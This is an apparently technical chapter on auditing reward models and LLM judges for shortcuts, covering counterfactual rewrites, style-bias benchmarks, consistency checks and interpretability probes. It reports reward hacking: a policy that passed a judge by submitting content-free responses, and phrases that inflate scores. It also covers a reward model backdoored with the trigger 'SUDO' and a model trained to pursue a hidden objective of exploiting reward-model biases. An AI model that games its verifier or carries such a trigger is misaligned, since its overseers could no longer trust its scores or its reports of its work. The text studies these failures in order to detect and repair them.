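Only the 200 exceptions distinguish the two verifiers. An auditor who suspects that a verifier relies on length can split existing data in this way. But if the correlation held in 99% of pairs, there would be only ten exceptions, and those might be unusual in other ways too, so it is often better to create exceptions deliberately.

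### Deleting information that the verifier should need

One simple test is to remove part of the input and have the verifier score the solution again. If the verifier gives a solution the same score without the question, it probably isn't checking whether the solution answers that question. A policy could then get a high reward with a tidy solution to an easier problem.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran this test on four mathematics verifiers. They deleted the question, or replaced it with one from another problem, and then used the verifier to choose among several solutions. The table shows average accuracy over four problem sets for two of the verifiers. One is a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, which chose among 16 solutions from a Qwen model. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama verifier that scores whole solutions,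 and it chose among 8 solutions from a much weaker Llama model.

| What the verifier received | Qwen solutions | Llama solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution and another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

The Qwen column is weak evidence, although it shows the smallest loss from deleting the question. Selection gained only 2.1 points there with the question, so a loss of 0.4 points could easily be chance. On two of the four sets, accuracy was slightly higher without the question. The Llama column is more informative, because selection gained 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so about 70% of the benefit did not depend on the question.

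Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. That may be too strong. Solutions often restate the quantities they use, and a competent person could also spot an arithmetic slip without seeing the question. The last row of the table counts in the verifiers' favour. It pairs each solution with another problem's question, which makes every solution wrong, so a perfect verifier would reject them all and have no basis for choosing. Accuracy should then fall to the level without selection, as it did in the Llama column.

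A more demanding version uses solutions that are sound but answer the wrong question, for example because they misread 15 as 51. The auditor takes a correct solution and changes one number in the question so that the solution no longer answers it, which should lower the score. Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in questions with random values and found that this changed scores more than deleting the question did, especially on grade-school problems. This suggests that the verifiers compared the question with the solution. However, the team measured only the size of each change, so the result doesn't show that the scores of previously correct solutions fell.

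The same method works for other inputs. For example, an auditor can test a verifier that checks citations by deleting the cited source or replacing it with one on a different subject.

### Changing one feature at a time

Deleting the question can't reveal whether a verifier rewards length. For that, the auditor needs a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in one feature only. If *Y*(1) is the version with the feature and *Y*(0) the version without it, the average effect of the feature on the score *R* for prompt *X* is

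$$\text{ATE} = E\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term from medical trials. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't measure the ATE of length, because long responses may also be more accurate or better organised.

Auditors usually have a language model produce the second version, with an instruction such as "make this response shorter and change nothing else". The model usually makes other changes too, such as correcting typos or smoothing the tone, and the verifier may reward those. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting the response a second time to restore the original feature, then comparing the two rewrites. Both have been through the language model, so both have the corrected typos.

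As an invented example, suppose a verifier adds 0.4 for length and 0.5 for polished writing, and that every rewrite polishes the text.

| Original response | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Length effect from one rewrite | Length effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, unpolished | 2.0 | 2.1 (short) | 2.5 (long) | 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1 | 2.5 − 2.1 = +0.4 |
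| Short, unpolished | 1.5 | 2.4 (long) | 2.0 (short) | 2.4 − 1.5 = +0.9 | 2.4 − 2.0 = +0.4 |

With one rewrite, the polish lowers the estimated effect of length when the original is long and raises it when the original is short. If 90% of the originals are long, the average estimate is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the verifier has no length bias. With two rewrites, the estimate is 0.4 regardless of how many originals are long.

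Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the error from single rewrites grew as the team added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

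The correction assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. Length can easily violate the first assumption, because a language model may add useful information when it lengthens an answer and remove some when it shortens one. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel this difference, since the long version still has more information than the short one. An auditor therefore has to read a sample of the pairs to see what the rewriting changed, and may need to tell the model to lengthen answers without adding facts.

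For several leading reward models of the time, the length effect was much smaller with double rewrites than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. One of the models had been trained to correct biases in another, including length bias. Reber and colleagues estimate that this training reduced length bias less than it seemed to, and that the model may have started to penalise complex responses.

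The size of an effect means little until the auditor compares it with the usual spread of scores. If scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, a length effect of 0.4 gives the longer of two otherwise identical responses an advantage 0.8 higher in GRPO. With a standard deviation of 4, the difference is only 0.1. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, such as a preference for long answers to essay questions and short answers to factual ones, so calculating the effect separately for each kind of prompt is worthwhile.

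### Setting the feature against quality

A feature may raise a verifier's scores without outweighing quality. An auditor can test whether it outweighs quality by giving the feature only to the worse of two responses.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave the correct one 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while a few extra words raised it by 0.19, enough to rank a wrong answer first.

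Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the team sorts into three groups. In "easy" comparisons the better response has the richer style, in "normal" ones the styles match, and in "hard" ones the worse response has the richer style. A verifier that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three groups.

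| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average, but it did worse than random guessing when style favoured the worse response. Its accuracy in that condition was 28.4% on mathematics. In log-odds, its overall accuracy was 2.1 when style favoured the better response, 1.1 when styles matched and −0.1 when style favoured the worse one. Quality therefore contributed about 1.1 and a richer style about 1.0 to 1.2, so style mattered roughly as much as substance for this model.

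SOLAR had the best hard accuracy of the 20 models with the highest overall averages, but its easy accuracy was even lower than its hard accuracy. It therefore seems to have scored plain responses higher rather than ignored style. An auditor should look at the gap between easy and hard accuracy in either direction. These scores are from 2024, and newer verifiers may do much better, but the test design is still useful.

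For features that are a matter of taste, the standard has to come from people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to create pairs that differed in length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three prompted LLM judges.

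Both the reward models and people liked lists. The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. Jargon and vagueness were more serious problems, with disagreement above 50%. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Without the human votes, the preference for lists would have looked like the worst of these biases.

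Matching the overall human rate isn't enough either. The reward models chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as mirroring human tendencies, but the models disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of the pairs. If a verifier and a group of people each prefer the sycophantic version in half of the cases, those can be completely different cases.

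The reward models' training data may explain some of these preferences. When only one of two responses used a list, the people who labelled the data preferred that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A model can learn to rely on such a correlation more heavily than people do.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models by training them on additional pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the losing response to include it, and kept the original label. This training lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, mainly through improvements on vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original models had not favoured either feature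 more than people did. This is plausible, because in the added pairs the feature appeared only in losing responses. However, with 100 pairs per feature, changes of 4 or 5 points could also be noise.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five newer, high-quality reward models and still found the familiar problems of length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found two less familiar ones: a preference for the styles of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers.

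### Submitting responses with no content

A response that contains no attempt at an answer is certainly wrong, so an auditor can use it to test a verifier without any labelling. The auditor can pair the same response with thousands of different questions. Any acceptance is a false positive, and a dangerous one, because a policy can produce that response on every prompt.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. A language model was judging the policy's responses by comparing them with reference answers. The policy had stopped solving the problems and was submitting very short responses that contained no solution, which the judge accepted. The team then tested a range of other judges, including leading commercial models of the time, and many accepted some content-free responses even when given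 the correct answer. Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

To fix this, they added negative examples to the judge's training data. They started with 160,000 labelled responses that other researchers had used to train a 7-billion-parameter judge. For 20,000 of these cases, they generated a new solution, kept only its first sentence, which usually announces what the solution will do, and labelled it as wrong. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one on all 180,000 examples.

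The original judge accepted one content-free response more than 10% of the time on a set of general reasoning questions. The new judges had false-positive rates near zero in most tests, although the larger one still accepted one response about 5% of the time on that set. These lower rates did not come from rejecting more responses of every kind, good and bad. The smaller judge's agreement with human verdicts was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree.

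None of the test responses appeared in the added training data, so the judges had learned more than a list of inputs to reject. But both the training examples and the test responses resembled the beginning of a solution or contained nothing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that phrases typical of the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the result, might also mislead a judge, and leave this to later work.

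The team also found that judges were much less vulnerable when the prompt left out the question. This is consistent with the deletion test, because a verifier usually doesn't need the question to match a response with a reference answer, but does need it to judge a solution without one. Before deleting an input, the auditor has to decide whether the verifier needs it for its task.

If a verifier accepts a content-free response on none of 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is 0.3%, by the rule in the section on labelled cases. This bound applies only to that response. If the verifier returns a continuous score, the auditor should also check where the response ranks among the policy's real attempts, because group-relative training can reinforce a low-scoring response if the rest of its group scores worse.

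### Checks that need no labels

An auditor can spot some contradictions in a judge's verdicts without knowing which response is better. If the judge prefers response A to response B when A comes first, and B to A when B comes first, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. The same is true if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

SAGE, a set of tests that Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, developed, measures both. For each of 650 questions there are six answers, which makes 15 pairs, and the judge compares every pair in both orders. Its verdict *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 if it prefers answer *i*, −1 if it prefers answer *j* and 0 for a tie, so a consistent judge has *y*ᵢⱼ = −*y*ⱼᵢ. The first measure is the share of pairs for which this fails:

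$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\,\big].$$

The second measure, TOV, is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, swapping the order of the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Even the best judges in the main tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model, as answers do in reinforcement learning. Judges were about three times as inconsistent in these cases as when the answers came from six models of very different ability.

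The first measure doesn't distinguish a preference for a position from random variation. A judge that always chooses the first answer is using position as a shortcut, while one that chooses at random has no shortcut but is no more useful. An auditor can distinguish these cases by repeating some comparisons in the same order and counting how often the first answer wins. Averaging the verdicts over both orders, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did with their answer options, cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling close answers apart.

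The two measures also overlap, so a high TOV is not independent evidence of circular preferences. Every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one verdict changed to fit a ranking. Human evaluators on difficult cases had an IPI of 0.332, or about 5 inconsistent pairs out of 15, and a TOV of 6.5. If both figures come from the same comparisons, the inconsistent pairs alone account for at least three quarters of the TOV.

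Feng and colleagues found that more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. Across 13 judges, the rank correlation between IPI and results on RewardBench 2, which has labelled answers, was 0.89. On a harder benchmark with deliberately misleading answers, it was 0.80. This correlation is useful when labels are scarce, but the judges differed greatly in general ability, and stronger models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. It is therefore weaker evidence for choosing between two judges of similar strength.

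Consistency also can't rule out most shortcuts. A verifier that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in both orders, and its verdicts never conflict, so it gets perfect scores on both measures. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it passes automatically whatever it has learned. The checks are useful for judges that compare responses, such as those used to train Kimi K2, and mainly for rejecting bad ones. Feng and colleagues found that having a judge write its own rubric before comparing answers reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, but a rubric that rewarded length might improve both measures too.

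### Searching for shortcuts that nobody suspected

Most of the tests so far require an auditor to name a feature first. *UNMASK* (2026) automates that step by searching a set of labelled texts for features that predict the label. In RewardBench 2, it found length and formatting on the "focus" questions, headings on the factual ones, and an instructional opening phrase on the mathematical ones. On the safety questions, an apologetic refusal identified the preferred response almost perfectly. The odds of being preferred were 161 times as high for responses with such a refusal as for those without one.

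That search didn't involve a verifier, so it found possible shortcuts in the data but no evidence that a model uses them. Not every such feature is a shortcut. Refusal, for example, is the right answer when a user asks for help with something dangerous. It becomes a shortcut only if the verifier also rewards it when the request is harmless. An auditor can test this by adding harmless requests that sound alarming, as RM-Bench does.

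*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that affect a particular reward model's scores. A language model, the explainer, compares two responses that the reward model scored differently and proposes features that might account for the difference. To test a proposed feature, the method rewrites the lower-scoring response to add it, which should raise that response's score, and rewrites the higher-scoring response to remove it, which should lower that one's score. The team then trained the explainer to make more proposals like those that passed both tests.

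The table shows how often proposals passed both tests when the explainer was Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model under examination | Before training on test results | After |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 42.9% |

If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the proposals would pass both tests by chance. The trained explainer does clearly better, but more than half of its proposals still fail, so an auditor should treat them as suggestions to test on new responses. Using both tests gives some protection against the problem Reber and colleagues identified. If rewriting also polishes the text, adding a feature is more likely to raise the score, but removing it is less likely to lower the score. Consistent with this, the test that adds a feature succeeded more often than the test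 that removes it in eight of the nine combinations of reward model and trained explainer.

The explainer may also be better at finding variants of known biases than entirely new ones, because its training data included two collections of known reward-model weaknesses, one of them from Bharadwaj and colleagues. After the search, the team selected features that seemed unrelated to quality, added them to losing responses, and fine-tuned the reward models on the resulting pairs. They report less reward hacking on two benchmarks and little loss of general ability. A similar repair overcorrected in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, so these repaired models need the same comparison with human preferences.

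Searching through many features also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 200 harmless features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten to look like biases. Retesting each finding on prompts not used in the search removes most of these false alarms.

### What the tests miss

A verifier can pass every test for length, lists and sycophancy and still reward some other feature that the tests didn't vary. Automatic search covers more features, but it can find only those that appear in the responses it examines. It can't find a phrase that the policy will first use after several hundred updates.

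The tests also cover a limited range of each feature. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the concise responses average 40 tokens and the longest correct ones average 423. A verifier that shows no length bias in this range may still favour a response of 5,000 tokens, and a policy in training can produce responses longer than any in the audit. Some shortcuts will therefore appear only when auditors repeat the tests on outputs from later in training.

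Even a verifier that passes its counterfactual tests can spread an unwanted feature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined four reward models that, in a keyword test, gave lower average scores to responses containing the term "AI" and more often preferred those without it. When they scored responses from a policy with this bias, all four gave higher average scores to the biased responses. The policy had written better responses when it included the bias, so the reward models could select the bias while favouring the responses for their quality. A counterfactual test measures what the verifier rewards with quality held fixed, so it can't detect this. The auditor has to compare the average scores of the policy's own responses with and without the feature. Counterfactual pairs were meant to replace this simple comparison, but it indicates what selection by the verifier will make more common.

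## What can interpretability methods show about how a verifier reaches its score?

Rewriting a response can show that a feature changes a verifier's score, but not how the verifier computes that score. Auditors can also examine the verifier's internal computation if they have its weights, but not if it is a commercial judge that returns only text.

A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted the usual tools for studying activations to scalar reward models. Such a model computes its score from the last token's final activation *h*:

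$$r = w\cdot h + b,$$

where *w* is a fixed list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *w*·*h* multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. In one of the models Nadaf examined, *h* has 4,096 numbers and comes out of the last of 32 layers.

| Method | What the auditor does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a simple formula to predict a feature from activations | The activations contain information about the feature |
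| Sparse autoencoder | Splits each activation into a few learned features | Certain features are active when the score is high |
| Attribution | Estimates how much each token or component contributes to the score | Where a cause might be |
| Patching or ablation | Replaces or removes part of an activation and recomputes the score | The score depends on that part |

### Information that is present but not used

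Suppose a probe finds a direction *v* for response length, meaning a list of numbers (scaled to length 1) such that *v*·*h* is larger for longer responses. The auditor can remove this direction from the activation and recompute the score:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v, \qquad r' = r - (w\cdot v)(v\cdot h).$$

The probe measures only *v*·*h*, the amount of length information in the activation. The score also depends on *w*·*v*, the weight that the verifier's last step gives to the direction *v*. The numbers below are invented.

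| Response | Original score | *v*·*h* | Score after removal if *w*·*v* = 0.3 | Score after removal if *w*·*v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, wrong | 2.0 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Shorter, correct | 1.6 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The probe works equally well whether *w*·*v* is 0.3 or 0, but the wrong response scored higher because of its length in the first case and for some other reason in the second.

A model can also contain the right information and still give the wrong answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), probes read the correct direction of causation from the models' activations at least 94% of the time. The models answered questions about cause and effect almost perfectly when choosing between options A and B, but often gave confident wrong answers when they had to reply yes or no. So even if a probe can read correctness from a yes/no judge's activations, the judge's verdicts may not use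 that information.

### Linear probes on judges

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues used probes to estimate the probability that a judge's verdict is correct (*Calibrating LLM Judges*, 2025). Each judge compares two responses, writes out its reasoning, expresses its uncertainty and gives a verdict. The probe's input is the last token's activation at one layer. The team trained the probes to minimise the Brier score on labelled verdicts, and probes on middle layers were the best calibrated. The data came from PPE, a collection of about 23,000 response pairs with either human preferences or known correct answers.

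The table compares the probe's ECE for two of the judges with that of two alternatives: the judge's stated confidence and the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority. Neither JudgeBench nor RewardBench was used to train the probes.

| Test data | Judge | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
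| PPE, preference | Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| PPE, preference | Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe needs only one verdict, so it takes about a tenth of the compute of sampling ten. It transferred well to JudgeBench, where it had the lowest ECE for all six judges in the main comparison, but on RewardBench it did worse than stated confidence for all six. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are right more often on RewardBench, so their usual overconfidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probe's conservative estimates are too low. They argue that conservative estimates are useful where false positives are especially harmful. But these estimates also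 mean that a probe, like other scores, needs recalibration when the difficulty of the data changes.

The probes were also better at correcting the judges' overall confidence than at identifying wrong verdicts. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 for Qwen 32B, 0.58 for Llama 70B and 0.52 for Llama 8B, where 0.50 is chance. For the Llama judges, assigning every verdict a confidence equal to the judge's accuracy might have been nearly as useful.

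This kind of probe doesn't explain the verdict, and Radharapu and colleagues leave it to later work to identify which features the probe detects. It may also need retraining whenever the judge changes. That would be inconvenient for a judge like Kimi K2's, which its developers keep updating during training.

### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a feature that the auditor has labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns features from the activations themselves. It encodes an activation as a much longer list *z*, most of which is zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

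$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² plus a penalty on the size of *z*, which limits how many features are active at once. An auditor then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and tries to name the feature. If the activation comes from just before the reward model's last step, the weight of feature *i* in the score is *w*·*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the *i*-th column of *W*_d.

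Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with 32,000 features at each of six layers. They used gradients to estimate every feature's effect on the score, then measured the actual effects of removing the top 300. Removing a feature active on the phrase "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Features active on web addresses lowered the score, and features active on admissions that the user was right raised it. They could use some of these features to write responses that scored higher than they deserved, such as a correct answer followed by "Thank you. No problem!"

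But removing the features rarely accounted for the whole difference in score, and one reader asked whether the method was better than looking at high-scoring responses. Another reader counted web addresses in the training data and found them only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199, so a text search could have revealed this shortcut without an autoencoder. The model was weak even for its time, so its features may not be typical of current verifiers, but the method is still worth comparing with a simple search. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies sparse autoencoders to preference data to find such patterns before anyone trains a verifier on them.

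In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, compared feature activity between preferred and rejected responses, and had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the features that differed most. This left 32 features out of 16,384. To test these features, they used them to select 5% of the training pairs, reversed the labels of those pairs and trained a new 1-billion-parameter reward model. Its safety accuracy on RewardBench was 71.8%, compared with 92.8% when they reversed a random 5%, but its accuracy on chat did not fall.

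The features therefore identified training pairs that matter for safety. But the experiment changed the training data, not the features inside a finished reward model, so it doesn't establish that the original model's scores depended on those features. Comparing high- and low-scoring responses can also pick out the wrong features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward solutions with 1,000 low-reward ones, but the high-reward solutions were also longer. A feature that distinguishes the two groups might represent good reasoning, length or having finished the solution.

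*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. The study changed pairs of responses in ways that should not affect which response is better, kept the changes that reversed a reward model's preference, and looked for features that had become unusually active. It then suppressed those features and scored the responses again.

The clearest result came from a reward model deliberately backdoored to reverse its preferences when a prompt contained the word "SUDO". On one dataset, suppressing the suspicious features restored the correct preference in 95.1% of cases and preserved 95.6% of the correct preferences on unchanged pairs. The same method without an autoencoder restored only 0.8%. Suppression worked less well on paraphrases, restoring 29.5% of preferences in one stronger reward model and 44.0% in another, perhaps because rewording changes many features slightly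 instead of a few features strongly.

The study also trained classifiers to recognise altered pairs. For paraphrases on the same dataset, a classifier that used one reward model's raw activations was right only 50.9% of the time, while one that used autoencoder features was right 94.6% of the time. The autoencoder computes its features from those activations, so the activations already contained the information the first classifier failed to use. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. However, the successful classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style rather than unstable judgments, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

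### Attribution and patching can disagree

One form of attribution measures how much the score would change if a token's representation changed slightly. This can help an auditor find a suspicious phrase, but a small change in a representation may not correspond to any real edit of the text. Another form divides the score among the model's components. Each layer adds its output to the running activation, so the final *h* is a sum, and multiplying each term by *w* gives that component's direct contribution to the score.

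Patching tests a component by changing it. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the second again with one activation copied from the first. If the answer changes from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the prompts. For a verifier, the two inputs can be a correct and a wrong response, and the result is the share of the score gap that the patch restores:

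$$\frac{r_{\text{patched}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

If the correct response scores 3, the wrong one scores 1 and the patched run scores 2.5, the share of the score gap recovered is 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this share can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and recommends checking the result with ablation, new examples and patches of unrelated activations.

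Nadaf compared attribution with patching on two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. He ranked 64 components by both methods for one pair of responses in each of three categories. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so the components that contributed most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's main processing block contributed 5.60 points, but replacing it barely changed the score. Replacing the corresponding block in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

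Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that other components compensate when one changes. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last block, because only a rescaling step and the scoring formula come after it. That block may have contributed about the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping its outputs would make no difference. The swap behind the 30-point change may have produced activations that no ordinary text would, since Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by only 6.4 points on average. Both methods need to be tested on more than six pairs before an auditor can learn much about these models from their disagreement, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a large contribution as a cause.

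### Auditing a verifier for length

An auditor can combine these methods to test whether length causes particular mistakes. The auditor starts with counterfactual pairs, as in the previous section, in which one version has extra words but no extra information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found it very difficult to predict the exact number of tokens from a reward model's compressed representation, and used the label "longer" or "shorter" instead.

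With those labels, the auditor can use the method of Fein and colleagues, who average the final activations of the two groups and take the difference as the direction:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}\rVert}.$$

The auditor should first check on new pairs that *v*·*h* is usually higher for the longer version, then remove *v* and score natural responses again. The most important test set contains pairs in which the longer response is worse. For comparison, the auditor also needs a set in which the longer response is better and a set in which the two responses are equally long.

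| Change in accuracy after removal | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Rises when the longer response is worse, falls when it is better, stays the same for equal lengths | The verifier relied on length |
| Falls in all three sets | The direction also carried information about quality |
| Similar after removing a direction for an unrelated feature | The effect is not specific to length |
| None in any set | The score does not depend much on this direction, but may still depend on length in another way |

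Suppose the first set has 400 pairs, and removing *v* corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 12. Accuracy then rises by 12 percentage points. If each of the 72 changes were equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, the two counts would typically differ by about 8 or 9, not 48, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

For a scalar reward model, removing *v* from the final activation helps estimate how much length contributed to the score of each natural response, including those that have no shorter counterpart. It adds no information about the average effect of length. With *v* defined as above, *w*·*v* is the average score difference between the long and short versions, divided by the distance between their average activations. An auditor could get that score difference from the counterfactual pairs without looking inside the model.

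A random direction is too easy a comparison. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, its cosine similarity with *w* is typically only about 0.016, so removing it hardly changes the score. Nadaf estimated directions for six concepts in Skywork, and their similarities with *w* ranged from 0.245 to 0.340. Adding any of them to the activation raised the score, including those for confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. The directions may therefore share some general property of the examples used to find them. Verbosity was also among the six, yet Skywork tended to favour the shorter version in three pairs of texts that differed in length. Three pairs are too few to establish how Skywork treats length, but an auditor who looked only at the verbosity direction might have reported a length bias that the verifier doesn't have.

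Finding no change can have several explanations. Opposite effects of length on different kinds of question might cancel out, as they can in tests with counterfactual pairs. Later layers might also recover length after the auditor has removed it from an earlier one. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that more complex predictors can often still find a concept after a linear method has removed it.

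### An audit with a known answer

Auditors rarely know which shortcuts a real model has learned, so it is hard to tell whether their methods found the right ones. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built a known flaw into a language model by training it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, then training it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit biases that the documents described but the second stage of training had not rewarded.

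Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the behaviour.

This is good evidence that access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the data. The training documents described the biases in plain language, so searching them was unusually effective. The model was also a policy that exploited reward models' biases, not a verifier that had them. When a verifier learns from human preferences to favour long answers, there is no document describing that bias. A similar contest in which researchers plant several shortcuts in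 a verifier would be a more direct test.

### From a finding to a better verifier

Naming a feature is often guesswork. Riggs and Brinkmann found features that seemed to respond to films and famous people, but couldn't use them to change scores as expected, and later suspected that the features responded to items in lists. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and people gave identical relevance ratings to over 80% of 500 features. This supports using GPT-4o to sort features by topic, but two raters who read the same examples can agree on a wrong interpretation.

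A sparse autoencoder also loses part of every activation, and the lost part may affect the score. The score depends on only one direction, *w*, so an autoencoder that reproduces 95% of the variation in *h* could still lose much of the variation along *w*. This may explain a side effect in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. The suppression method replaces the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. For one reward model, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%, almost regardless of which features the method suppressed. A second method kept the original score and added a learned correction based on the features, and accuracy stayed between 82.6% and 84.3%. Before suppressing any features, an auditor should measure how much the reconstruction alone changes the scores.

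*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model and computes the score from its features. This avoids the mismatch between the explanation and the original score, but the features still need names.

The causal experiments described here also used scalar reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot now use judges that write a rationale or compare responses. For a judge that ends with "yes" or "no", an auditor can use the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words as *r*. But the rationale usually determines the verdict before the last token, so removing a length direction only at that token may not change *r*, even if length influenced the rationale. The auditor would have to remove the direction at every token while the judge writes a new rationale, which could make the rationale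 worse.

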